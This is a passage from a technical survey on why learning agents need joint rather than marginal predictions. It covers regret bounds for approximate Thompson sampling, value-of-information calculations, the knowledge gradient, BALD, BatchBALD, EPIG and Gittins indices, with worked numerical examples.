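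A recommender that multiplies its marginals estimates a success rate of 0.85 for films 3 and 4, where the correct rate is 0.87, and 0.75 for films 1 and 2, where the correct rate is nearly 1. It therefore recommends films 3 and 4. Its estimate for that pair is about right, so checking the results of its recommendations would not reveal the mistake.

As with the two patients' recoveries, the dependence exists only because something is unknown, here the user's type. It would also matter if the recommender suggested films one at a time. Film 1 would then be a good first suggestion despite its lower marginal probability, because the user's reaction would reveal their type and so determine every later recommendation.

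### How much reward an inaccurate joint prediction can cost

For a single decision, the loss from an inaccurate joint prediction has a general limit. Suppose the reward $r(a, y_1, \dots, y_\tau)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the action $a$ and on $\tau$ outcomes. The agent takes the action $\hat{a}$ with the highest expected reward under its own joint prediction. Let $d_\tau$ be the expected KL divergence between the joint prediction of the exact posterior and that of the agent. Proposition 2.1 of Wen and colleagues is

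$$\mathbb{E}[r(\hat{a}, Y_{1:\tau})] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[r(a, Y_{1:\tau})] - \sqrt{2 d_\tau}.$$

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality: if two distributions have a KL divergence of $d$, the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most $\sqrt{d/2}$. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent misjudges the expected reward of any action by at most the same amount. In the worst case, it underrates the best action and overrates its chosen action by $\sqrt{d/2}$ each, for a total loss of $\sqrt{2d}$.

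The bound holds for every action set and every reward function of this kind, so the designer does not have to know in advance which decisions the agent will face. A small divergence guarantees good decisions, since a divergence of 0.001 limits the loss to 0.045 and a divergence of 0.01 limits it to 0.14. At 0.5 the limit reaches 1, the largest possible loss, and the bound is useless. A large divergence does not imply bad decisions, however. In the film example, multiplying the marginals for all four films gives a divergence of about 0.75, but the loss is only 0.13.

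The order $\tau$ must be large enough to include every outcome the reward depends on. Marginal predictions ($\tau = 1$) are enough to decide whether to treat one patient, but the recommender needs accurate joint predictions for pairs ($\tau = 2$).

Wen and colleagues keep $\tau$ finite rather than compare the agent's posterior over environments with the exact posterior. Under some technical conditions, $d_\tau$ approaches the divergence between the two posteriors as $\tau$ grows, but that divergence is often infinite. For example, an ensemble of ten networks gives positive probability to only ten environments, while the exact posterior usually covers infinitely many. Keeping $\tau$ finite also allows them to rank agents by log loss on test data.

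Wang, Sun and Grosse argued in 2021 that joint log loss adds little in practice, because the marginal losses almost entirely determine it. They proposed measuring the correlations between predictions instead. Wen and colleagues reply that a small joint loss ensures good decisions, but a small marginal loss does not. The two positions are compatible. Osband and colleagues note in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that the labels of randomly drawn high-dimensional inputs are usually almost independent. A joint score over a few of them therefore differs little from a marginal one. But a bandit agent takes the same action many times, and the outcomes of that action can depend strongly on one another.

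### Exact marginals and random decisions

Marginal predictions offer no comparable guarantee. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent with exact marginal predictions does no better than one that guesses at random.

In terms of the fixed coin, the agent has to call heads or tails for each of $\tau$ tosses before seeing any of them, where $\tau$ is even. The reward is

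$$r = 1 - \left(\frac{\text{right calls} - \text{wrong calls}}{\tau}\right)^2,$$

which is highest when exactly half of the calls are right. With two tosses, calling heads once and tails once always gives one right call and a reward of 1. Calling the same side twice gives two right calls or two wrong ones, and a reward of 0. An agent that multiplies its marginals treats the tosses as independent and calculates an expected reward of 1/2 for all four combinations. It therefore chooses among them at random and earns 1/2 on average.

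For general $\tau$, the agent calculates an expected reward of $1 - 1/\tau$ for each of the $2^\tau$ actions. Choosing at random does earn this much on average, while any evenly split set of calls earns 1. The shortfall is 0.5 for two tosses but only 0.1 for ten, so an agent that does no better than random guessing loses much reward here only when $\tau$ is small. The theorem proves only that such problems exist, and the bandit with one informative action is better evidence that they arise naturally.

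### What an agent must remember

An agent may need joint information even if its only task is to predict the next outcome. Wen and colleagues consider a stream of inputs and outcomes that the agent's predictions do not affect. The agent keeps parameters $\theta_t$ instead of the whole dataset $\mathcal{D}_t$. It computes $\theta_{t+1}$ from $\theta_t$, the newest input and outcome, and the time, as a neural network does when it takes one gradient step per example. Its score depends only on its marginal predictions and is the sum of the expected KL divergences between the exact posterior's prediction of each next outcome and the agent's.

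Suppose that this sum, from round $t$ to the end of the stream at $T$, is at most $\epsilon$. Theorem 4.1 then gives

$$I(Y_{t+1:T};\, \theta_t \mid X_{t:T-1}) \;\ge\; I(Y_{t+1:T};\, \mathcal{D}_t \mid X_{t:T-1}) - \epsilon.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing $\theta_t$ or $\mathcal{D}_t$ reduces the expected log loss of predicting all the remaining outcomes jointly. The parameters must retain all but $\epsilon$ of the information in the data that helps predict these outcomes jointly.

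For example, suppose that one advert has had 1 click from 3 visitors and another has had 399 clicks from 998. With flat priors, the forecast probability that the next visitor clicks is 0.4 for both. If that visitor does click, the forecast should rise to 0.5 for the first advert but only to 0.4006 for the second. An agent that stores only the two forecasts cannot make these updates, because it also needs the number of visitors who have seen each advert. For a given forecast, that number affects the joint prediction for the next two visitors but not the marginal prediction for the next one.

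The proof splits the divergence over all remaining outcomes into one-step divergences, each conditional on the outcomes before it. The agent's later parameters depend on the old data only through $\theta_t$. The best joint prediction from $\theta_t$ is therefore at least as accurate as the agent's successive marginal predictions, which lose at most $\epsilon$ in total.

An agent that stores all its data meets this requirement automatically, so the theorem matters for agents with limited memory. The theorem shows that the parameters must contain the information, but not that the agent can easily compute a joint prediction from them. Wen and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for bandits.

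### A regret bound for approximate Thompson sampling

For bandits, they prove instead that accurate joint predictions are sufficient for low regret. The proof concerns a version of Thompson sampling, a method that draws one possible environment from the posterior and takes the best action in it. Each of the $K$ actions gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability $p_k$ and 0 otherwise. The prior over these probabilities can have any form, so trying one action may reveal something about others.

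In each round, the agent uses its joint prediction to simulate the outcome of every action in each of $\tau$ rounds. It then updates the original prior on these simulated outcomes alone and samples a set of success rates $\hat{p}_1, \dots, \hat{p}_K$ from the resulting posterior. It takes the action with the highest $\hat{p}_k$, observes the real outcome and updates its parameters. With an exact joint prediction and unlimited $\tau$, this is ordinary Thompson sampling.

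Suppose that, in every round, the expected KL divergence between the correct joint prediction of the $\tau$ simulated rounds and the agent's is at most $\epsilon$. Theorem 5.1 then states that

$$\text{Regret}(T) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} K T \log K} \;+\; \frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}\,T \;+\; \sqrt{2\epsilon}\,T.$$

The table evaluates the bound for ten actions, $\tau = 10{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$.

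| Source of regret | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by exact Thompson sampling | 339 | 3,393 |
| Finite number of simulated rounds | 707 | 70,711 |
| Error in the joint prediction | 447 | 44,721 |

Over 10,000 rounds the bound totals about 1,500, while choosing at random loses about 4,100 if the ten success rates are independent with flat priors. Over a million rounds, nearly all of the bound comes from the terms for simulation and prediction error, because both grow in proportion to $T$. So if $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ stay fixed, the theorem does not guarantee that the average regret per round approaches zero.

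The proof introduces a substitute $\tilde{A}$ for the best action $A^*$. $\tilde{A}$ is the best action under success rates $\tilde{p}$ drawn from the posterior one would have after observing $\tau$ rounds of outcomes from the real environment. The expected regret in one round is then the reward lost by taking $\tilde{A}$ instead of $A^*$, plus the further reward lost by taking the agent's action $A_t$ instead of $\tilde{A}$.

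The gap between $A^*$ and $\tilde{A}$ is at most the largest difference between a drawn rate $\tilde{p}_k$ and the true rate $p_k$. Each difference averages at most $1/\sqrt{2\tau}$, and adding this bound over all $K$ rates gives the simulation term.

To bound the gap between $\tilde{A}$ and $A_t$, suppose first that the joint prediction is exact, so that $A_t$ has the same distribution as $\tilde{A}$ given the history. The expected loss in a round is then at most $\sqrt{K/2}$ times the square root of the information gained about $\tilde{A}$, so the agent can lose much reward only if it also learns much about $\tilde{A}$. There are $K$ candidates for $\tilde{A}$, so the total information cannot exceed $\log K$, and summing over the rounds gives the learning term. If the joint prediction is inexact, Pinsker's inequality limits the resulting change in the distribution of the agent's action,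 which adds at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ to the expected loss per round.

The simulation term alone is at least $T$, the largest possible regret, unless $\tau$ is greater than $K^2/2$, which is 50 for ten actions and 5,000 for a hundred. Wen and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that good predictions of order $K$ are sufficient for efficient exploration. Their exact condition is $\tau \ge K/\epsilon$, which gives the 10,000 used in the table. At $\tau = K/\epsilon$, the simulation term is $T\sqrt{K\epsilon/2}$. To keep this term a fixed fraction of $T$ as the number of actions grows, $\epsilon$ has to shrink like $1/K$, so $\tau$ has to grow like $K^2$.

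This requirement seems to come from the proof, not the problem. The proof bounds the largest of $K$ differences by their sum, which is loose. A standard bound on the largest difference would give $\sqrt{2 \log K / \tau}$ per round, lowering the 707 in the table to about 215. The simulation term would then stay below $T$ once $\tau$ exceeded $2 \log K$.

The condition on prediction error is more demanding. With ten actions and $\tau = 10{,}000$, it limits the total divergence over 100,000 simulated outcomes to 0.001. Increasing $\tau$ makes the condition harder to meet, because the divergence can only grow as more rounds are simulated. The condition also has to hold in every round, on the data that the agent's own choices produce.

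The theorem covers one algorithm in bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. It shows that accurate joint predictions are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. An agent with poor joint predictions may still choose well if its errors don't change which action looks best. The algorithm also needs the true prior to interpret its simulated outcomes, and this step can take a lot of computation. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the agent could instead average the simulated outcomes of each action. They also conjecture that similar bounds hold for rewards with unbounded noise and for reinforcement learning, where the agent learns to act in an MDP.

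### From prediction loss to regret

In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) use the averaging step and prove a regret bound for it. They train a sequence model on past tasks to predict an action's next outcome from its earlier ones. To choose an action, the agent repeatedly draws a next outcome from the model and adds it to the history, until every action has $T$ real or simulated outcomes. It then takes the action with the highest average.

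Each draw uses only a marginal prediction, but it is conditional on the earlier outcomes, so the draws together form a joint prediction. A simulated sequence is all heads or all tails for the fixed coin, and about half heads for the fair coin. The agent therefore tries the fixed coin about half the time until it has seen that coin tossed.

The agent again can't tell the coins apart if it draws only one outcome per action. If it draws many outcomes without adding each one to the history before drawing the next, both coins average about 1/2 and the agent acts greedily. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) reports that simulating several steps was up to 60% more efficient in bandits than one-step prediction.

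Let $\delta$ be the model's excess log loss on a sequence of $T$ outcomes for one action, compared with a model that knows the true distribution over tasks. The regret per round is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K \log K}{2T}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{2}\,\delta}.$$

With 10,000 rounds and a total excess loss of 0.001 over ten actions, this gives a regret of about $339 + 224$. The proof treats the sequence model as a simulator of bandit tasks. For any way of choosing actions, the regret in real tasks exceeds the regret in simulated ones by at most the $\delta$ term. In the simulated tasks, the algorithm is exact Thompson sampling, for which the learning term was already known.

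This bound has no simulation term and allows any type of outcome, as long as the reward lies between 0 and 1. It also depends on a quantity that ordinary training reduces. Cai and colleagues object that a low validation loss does not appear to guarantee a small divergence in Wen and colleagues' theorem. However, their own bound assumes that actions are independent and that the order of an action's outcomes carries no information. It is also an average over tasks like those in the training data. $\delta$ cannot be measured directly, because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on real data.

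The $\delta$ term does not shrink as the agent gathers more data. If the model wrongly rules out an action, the agent never tries it and so never collects the data that would correct the model. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the regret per round stays constant for this reason, so a better proof could not remove the problem in general.

*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to contextual bandits. The agent fills in all missing outcomes, fits a policy to the completed dataset and follows that policy for one round. If the model is exact, the regret per round relative to the policy fitted to complete real data is at most $\sqrt{KH/(2T)}$, where $H$ is the entropy of that policy's choices over the $T$ contexts, given the information available at the start. If prior information, such as the text of a news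 article, already rules out most policies, $H$ is small and the agent has less to learn. An inexact model adds a penalty that again depends only on its prediction loss.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent knows the distribution of contexts and that its actions don't affect which contexts arrive, so their result doesn't apply to MDPs.

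## Computing the value of information

With a good joint prediction, an agent can calculate the value of an observation before making it. The calculation comes from 1960s decision theory. Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, credit Howard (1966) with the groundwork, and Raiffa and Schlaifer with applying it to choosing the best alternative from noisy measurements.

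### Perfect and sample information

Let $u(a, Y)$ be the payoff of action $a$ when the outcomes are $Y$, and let $O$ be an observation that the agent could make before choosing. Without $O$, the agent can do no better than take the action with the highest expected payoff. With $O$, it can take a different action for each result. The value of information is the gain:

$$\text{VOI}(O) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,Y) \mid O]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,Y)].$$

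This is an expected maximum minus a maximum of expectations. It is never negative, because the agent is free to ignore $O$.

If $O$ reveals the whole environment, the formula gives the value of perfect information, which *Using social values in the prioritization of research* attributes to Raiffa and Schlaifer. If $O$ is a dataset of a particular size, it gives the value of sample information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* also describes an intermediate case, the value of learning one unknown exactly while the others stay uncertain. No study can be worth more than perfect information, so any study that costs more than that value can be ruled out before it is designed.

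The new drug from the earlier example has a marginal forecast of 0.5 for the next patient, who is young. A standard drug cures young patients with probability 0.55, so without more data the physician prescribes that one. Suppose the physician can first see how another young patient responds to the new drug. If that patient recovers, which has probability 0.5, the forecast for the next one rises to 0.68 and the physician switches to the new drug. Otherwise the forecast falls to 0.32 and the physician stays with the standard drug. The expected maximum is $0.5 \times 0.68 + 0.5 \times 0.55 = 0.615$, so the observation is worth $0.615 - 0.55 = 0.065$.

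| Observation before the next young patient | Value |
|---|---|
| An old patient's response to the new drug | 0.040 |
| A young patient's response to the new drug | 0.065 |
| Whether the new drug works | 0.125 |

Observing a young patient's response to the new drug requires giving that patient the drug, which lowers their chance of recovery by 0.05. The trial raises the chance of recovery by 0.065 for every later young patient, so it is worthwhile even if there is only one.

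### Why the value depends on the joint prediction

If $O$ is independent of $Y$, then $\mathbb{E}[u(a,Y) \mid O] = \mathbb{E}[u(a,Y)]$ for every action, so the two terms of the formula are equal and the observation has no value. An observation therefore has value only if it is dependent on the outcomes that matter later. An agent that multiplies its marginals treats them as independent, so it computes a value of zero for every observation. In the drug example, its forecast for the next young patient would stay at 0.5 whatever happened to the previous one, and it would never prescribe the new drug.

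Weak dependence also limits the value. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality bounds how far any result can shift the expected payoff of an action. Averaging over results gives

$$\text{VOI}(O) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(O; Y)},$$

where $I(O;Y)$ is the mutual information between the observation and the outcomes. One young patient's response carries 0.066 units of information (nats, from natural logarithms) about the next one's, so it could be worth at most 0.18. Its actual value is 0.065.

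For the fair and fixed coins, the gain is easy to calculate. Ten tosses of the fair coin give 5 expected heads. Starting with the fixed coin gives 0.5 from the first toss and then, with equal probability, nine certain heads or an expected 4.5 from the fair coin:

$$0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 9 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4.5 = 7.25.$$

The first toss sacrifices no expected heads, since both coins have the same marginal forecast, and the information it provides adds 0.25 expected heads in each of the nine remaining rounds. With $T$ rounds the total gain is $(T-1)/4$, and information gained in the last round has no value.

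### The knowledge gradient

For outcomes with many possible values, the expected maximum can be hard to calculate. It becomes easy if the agent's uncertainty about the actions' values is Gaussian. Let the true values $\mu$ have means $\theta_i$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. One sample of action $x$ returns $\mu_x$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_W^2$, so the forecast for the sample has variance $\Sigma_{xx} + \sigma_W^2$. Each estimate then moves in proportion to its covariance with action $x$:

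$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \frac{\Sigma_{ix}}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{xx} + \sigma_W^2}}\, Z,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, the same one for every action. The knowledge gradient of action $x$ is the expected rise in the highest estimate,

$$\text{KG}_x = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \theta_i'\big] - \max_i \theta_i,$$

and the policy of the same name samples the action for which it is largest. By definition this is the best policy when one measurement remains. Wang and Powell add that it finds the best alternative if the number of measurements grows without limit.

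Consider two arms, each with mean 0 and variance 1, whose values have correlation $r$, and let the noise variance be 1. After a sample of the first arm, the estimates are $Z/\sqrt{2}$ and $rZ/\sqrt{2}$. The higher of them equals the second plus the positive part of $(1-r)Z/\sqrt{2}$. The second averages zero, and the positive part of $Z$ averages 0.399, so

$$\text{KG}_1 = \frac{0.399}{\sqrt{2}}(1-r) \approx 0.282\,(1-r).$$

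| Correlation | Value of one sample | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.028 | 0.178 |
| 0 | 0.282 | 0.564 |
| −0.9 | 0.536 | 0.778 |

The marginal predictions are the same in all three rows, yet one sample is worth 19 times as much in the last row as in the first. A good result raises both estimates almost equally when the correlation is 0.9, so it gives little information about which arm is better, whereas at −0.9 it raises one estimate and lowers the other.

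Correlation can make it worthwhile to sample an action that the agent would never choose for its reward. Let actions A and B be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Action C has mean −5 and variance 1, and its value has a correlation of 0.7 with A's and −0.7 with B's. One sample of C separates the estimates of A and B by $1.4\,|Z|/\sqrt{2}$ and is worth 0.395, compared with 0.282 for a sample of A or B. An agent that treated the three actions as independent would value a sample of C at less than a trillionth, because C has practically no chance of becoming the best choice.

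These figures apply when measuring gives up no reward and only the final choice counts. In a bandit, each measurement is also a round of play, so its reward counts too. The simplest adjustment scores each action by its estimated reward plus its knowledge gradient times the number of rounds left, as though learning stopped after this round. Compared with sampling A, sampling C loses 5 in this round and gains 0.113 in each later round, so it takes 45 later rounds to make up the loss.

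### Information gain in place of decision value

The knowledge gradient requires a list of actions and their payoffs. These may be unavailable in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which inputs to pay people to label, because the finished network may serve many purposes. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) note that the loss function or the test inputs may be unknown at this stage, and that calculating expected losses often takes a lot of computation even when both are known. They instead choose the input whose label is expected to give the most information about the model's parameters $\theta$.

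Their score, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), is the expected fall in the entropy $H$ of the parameters. Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity is also a difference between entropies of the label $y$:

$$\text{BALD}(x) = H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_y H[\theta \mid x, y] = H[y \mid x] - \mathbb{E}_\theta H[y \mid x, \theta].$$

The first form requires a trial update of the posterior for each candidate input and each possible label, so 1,000 digit images with ten possible labels require 10,000 updates. The second needs only predictions from networks drawn from the current posterior. The quantity is high when each network is confident but they disagree, hence the name. It is also the entropy version of epistemic uncertainty, which Simeone and Romano describe as central to Bayesian active learning.

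BALD distinguishes the two coins, which the marginal forecast cannot do. Both have an entropy of 0.69, but the fair coin has a BALD score of 0 and the fixed coin a score of 0.69. Houlsby and colleagues contrast BALD with selection by predictive entropy alone, which in classification tends to request labels repeatedly in noisy regions where no label would reduce the uncertainty.

### BatchBALD and redundant queries

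Retraining a network after every label is slow, so in practice people request labels in batches. The obvious method takes the inputs with the highest BALD scores. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, point out that this counts shared information twice. Two tosses of one fixed coin score $2 \times 0.69 = 1.39$, though the second toss adds no information. It would be better to toss that coin once and then toss a second fixed coin that lands heads with probability 0.8. The second coin alone scores only 0.50, but the pair gives 1.19, compared with 0.69 from tossing the first coin twice.

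BatchBALD scores the batch as a whole by the information that all its labels together give about the parameters:

$$I(y_1, \dots, y_b;\, \theta) = H[y_1, \dots, y_b] - \sum_{i=1}^{b} \mathbb{E}_\theta H[y_i \mid \theta].$$

The first term is the entropy of the joint prediction. Computing it for ten images of digits involves $10^{10}$ combinations of labels, so Kirsch and colleagues calculated it exactly for roughly the first four images and then estimated it from samples. They built the batch greedily, at each step adding the input that raised the score most. Because the score has diminishing returns, the greedy batch is guaranteed to achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest possible score.

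Their networks used dropout, which creates many networks from one by switching off random selections of units. To capture dependence between inputs, they had to apply each selection to every input in the batch. With a fresh selection for each input, the predictions would be independent, and the joint entropy would equal the sum of the individual entropies.

BALD in batches of ten did worse than random selection on a version of the MNIST digits with three slightly noisy copies of every training image, while BatchBALD kept its accuracy. On ordinary MNIST, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy and BALD needed 250. The medians come from six runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

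*Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives a two-class example in which BatchBALD still selects similar inputs, and attributes this to a failure to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. However, some repetition is reasonable when labels are noisy. Observing a second young patient on the new drug adds information, whereas a second toss of the fixed coin adds none.

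### EPIG and the predictions that matter

Information about a model's parameters need not improve any prediction of interest. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* with a Gaussian process, a model that puts a joint Gaussian distribution on a function's values at all inputs. In their example, the function's values are strongly correlated at nearby inputs and almost uncorrelated at distant ones. The predictions of interest are at inputs between 0 and 1, but the observations are at $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$. With $M = 10$, the ten observations are practically independent, and each gives 0.35 nats of information, for a total of 3.5. Their covariance with the function's value at any input between 0 and 1 is below $10^{-34}$. As $M$ grows, the BALD score goes to infinity, while the information about the predictions of interest goes to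 zero.

Their replacement, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), measures how much the label $y$ of a candidate input $x$ would reveal about the label $y_*$ of a target input $x_*$, drawn from the inputs on which the network will have to make predictions:

$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p(y, y_* \mid x, x_*) \,\|\, p(y \mid x)\, p(y_* \mid x_*)\big)\Big].$$

The term inside the brackets is the divergence between the joint prediction for two inputs and the product of their marginals. Any model that makes joint predictions by multiplying its marginals therefore has an EPIG of zero everywhere.

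Suppose all future patients of the new drug will be old. One young patient's response gives 0.030 nats of information about an old patient's recovery, while an old patient's response gives only 0.014, because the drug makes a bigger difference to young patients. The most useful candidate is therefore unlike the targets. Bickford Smith and colleagues raise this possibility as an objection to the simpler remedy of discarding candidates that look unrepresentative and applying BALD to the rest.

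They compared the two scores on a task with two-dimensional inputs, two classes and a pool of 100,000 unlabelled points. They did 100 runs, each starting with four labels and ending with 50. BALD selected points at the extremes of the input space and did far worse than random selection, while EPIG performed well on the same pool. BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew, because the inputs came from a heavy-tailed distribution and a larger pool contained more extreme points. This distribution favours EPIG, but large collections of scraped images or text also contain many unusual items.

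The results on real data were less one-sided. EPIG beat or matched BALD on three standard datasets. The clearest gain came when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG also kept its advantage on the digit tasks when the target inputs came from the pool, without any knowledge of the real targets. In classification, EPIG takes more computation than BALD because it is calculated over every target input as well as every sampled network.

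*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces EPIG to a score that MacKay proposed in 1992, and adds a version that treats a set of target inputs jointly. EPIG averages over targets one at a time, so it misses a label that is informative about two targets together but about neither alone. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) uses EPIG with Gaussian-process regression, where the score is much easier to calculate because the fall in predictive entropy does not depend on the label's value.

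### Where information gain and decision value part

EPIG is the exact value of information when the decision is to report a probability distribution for $y_*$ and the utility is the negative log loss. The highest expected utility is then the negative entropy of $y_*$, so the value of seeing $y$ first is the mutual information between the two labels. For any other decision, EPIG is a proxy that may rank observations wrongly.

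Suppose drug A has a known success rate of 0.7. Drug B's rate is 0.1 or 0.6 with equal probability. Drug C's rate is 0.9 with probability 0.1 and 0.5 otherwise. Learning B's rate gives 0.69 nats of information but is worth nothing, because A is better in either case. Learning C's rate gives only 0.33 nats but is worth $0.1 \times (0.9 - 0.7) = 0.02$ more successes per patient on average. An agent that ranks observations by how much they reveal about success rates would study B first.

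Information-directed sampling measures information about which action is best. This avoids that mistake, because B's rate doesn't affect which drug is best, but this measure still leaves out the size of the gain. If C's higher rate were 0.71 instead of 0.9, learning C's rate would still give 0.33 nats, but the value of that information would fall to 0.001.

The earlier bound $\sqrt{I/2}$ explains why information gain works as well as it does. An observation with almost no information about the relevant outcomes can't be worth much, so scoring data with a measure like EPIG reliably filters out useless data, even when it ranks the rest in the wrong order. In tests by Houlsby and colleagues, BALD compared well with decision-based methods that had access to more information and needed far more computation. And when a network's later uses are unknown, there may be no decision value to calculate.

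### Planning over all later observations

All of these scores are computed as if the next observation, or the next batch, were the last. The exact value depends on what the agent would do after each result, including which further observations it would make. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) explain that computing the exact value requires valuing every possible sequence of observations, and that designers of diagnostic systems have therefore assumed that only one more test will follow.

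For one kind of bandit, an exact solution is practical. The actions must be independent, only the chosen action's posterior may change, and a reward $t$ rounds ahead must count for $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1 and no final round. John Gittins proved in the 1970s that the best policy then calculates an index for each action separately and takes the action with the highest. The Gittins index is the highest average discounted reward that the action can yield if the agent may stop taking it at any time:

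$$\nu = \max_{\tau} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\big]},$$

where $\tau \ge 1$ is the stopping time and may depend on the results. For the fixed coin, the agent should stop after one toss if it lands tails and never stop if it lands heads. The numerator is $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$, the denominator is that plus $\frac{1}{2}$, and the index is

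$$\nu = \frac{1}{2 - \gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the fixed coin's index is 0.91. The agent should toss it before any coin known to land heads less than 91% of the time, although the marginal forecast for the fixed coin is 0.5. The fair coin has an index of 0.5 because there is nothing to learn about it.

Gittins's result divides a problem with $K$ actions into $K$ small ones. This division fails when the actions are correlated, because trying one action then changes the posterior for the others. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) points out that a single trial can then be informative about many actions, so ignoring the correlations should do more harm as that number grows.

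The general formulation is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which makes the posterior part of the state. Let $s$ be the ordinary state, $b$ the posterior, and $V_n(s,b)$ the highest expected reward over the $n$ steps that remain. Then

$$V_n(s, b) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + V_{n-1}(s', b') \,\big|\, s, b, a \,\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $b'$ is the posterior after the agent has seen $r$ and $s'$. The equation needs no separate bonus for exploration. An informative action leads to posteriors from which the agent can earn more, and $V_{n-1}$ includes those earnings. The calculation of 7.25 heads was a small Bayes-adaptive MDP in which the fixed coin's posterior could take three forms: unknown, always heads and always tails.

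Most problems have too many possible posteriors to enumerate. With independent actions and beta priors, two actions over ten rounds give 1,001 possible sets of success and failure counts, and ten actions over 100 rounds give about $3 \times 10^{22}$. A neural network's posterior cannot be summarized so briefly, and an agent would have to approximate it again after every imagined result. The problem is still hard if the agent maximizes information instead of payoffs. Houlsby and colleagues note that choosing the best set of labels is NP-hard in general, meaning no efficient method is known.

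### When one step is too short

The one-step approximation fails when a single observation can't change the decision but several could. Suppose the standard drug has a known success rate of 0.7 and the new drug's rate has a flat prior. One success raises the new drug's posterior mean to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so the physician prescribes the standard drug whatever the result. Two successes out of two have probability 1/3 and raise the mean to 3/4, so two trials are worth $\frac{1}{3} \times 0.05$.

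| Trials of the new drug | Value per later patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.036 |
| Unlimited | 0.045 |

An agent that looks only one step ahead would never run the first trial if running it had any cost. But EPIG gives that trial a score of 0.057, because the result improves the forecast for the next patient on the new drug.

With Gaussian values, a single sample always has some value, but it can be negligible. For example, if an action has mean −1 and variance 1, the noise variance is 100, and the alternative is certain to give 0, one sample is worth less than $10^{-25}$, while a hundred samples are worth 0.025. Wang and Powell prove that for every independent Gaussian prior with noisy measurements, there are cases in which another measurement of an action becomes more valuable as data accumulate. The knowledge gradient would be guaranteed at least 63%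 of the best achievable result if returns always diminished, so this guarantee does not apply in general. The policy still performed competitively in their simulations, especially in the early rounds.

*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) separates two kinds of error. The agent may stop measuring too early, as with the new drug, or it may continue but measure the wrong item. A related mistake is to spread measurements over too many items. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* finds that when there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some of them. Suppose there are 100 actions with independent standard normal values, a noise variance of 100 and a budget of 100 measurements. Measuring each action once and choosing the one with the highest estimate gives an expected value of 0.25. Measuring only ten actions, ten times each,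 gives 0.46.

How common the problem is depends on what counts as a small amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, credits Radner and Stiglitz (1984) with observing that returns to information may not diminish, and shows that they always do under one natural measure of the amount of information. In the drug example, a study with a 10% chance of revealing the new drug's exact success rate would be worth a tenth of 0.045, whereas one trial is worth nothing. But an agent that gathers data one noisy result at a time usually faces choices like the single trial.

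A partial remedy is to value blocks of repeated trials. An agent that values two trials of the new drug together computes a value of 0.017 and can begin testing. Heckerman and colleagues use large-sample statistics to approximate the value of many tests at once. But repeating the same trial does not help when the agent needs several different observations. Say a treatment works only if two of a patient's genes match, and each gene is equally likely to be either of two types. Testing one gene leaves the probability of success at 0.5, however often the test is repeated, but testing both genes shows whether the treatment will work. The first test scores zero under both the knowledge gradient and EPIG. It scores 0.69 under BALD because it reveals one of the unknown facts, so BALD leads to the right data here even though it ignores the decision.

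## Building a neural network that makes joint predictions

The knowledge gradient, BALD and EPIG all start from a joint prediction, and an ordinary classifier provides only marginal ones. For an input $x$, the network computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. After training, the weights $\theta$ stay fixed and the network processes each input separately, so the only joint prediction it allows is the product

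$$\hat{P}(y_{1:\tau} \mid x_{1:\tau}) = \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \text{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x_t)\big)_{y_t}.$$

Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and a network trained on scans from the old one gives a probability of disease of 0.6 for scan A and 0.4 for scan B, both from the new machine. Much of the uncertainty is about how diseased tissue looks on the new machine, so it affects both predictions. A biopsy that confirms disease in A should therefore change the prediction for B. But if the joint prediction is just the product of the two probabilities, the probability for B stays at 0.4.

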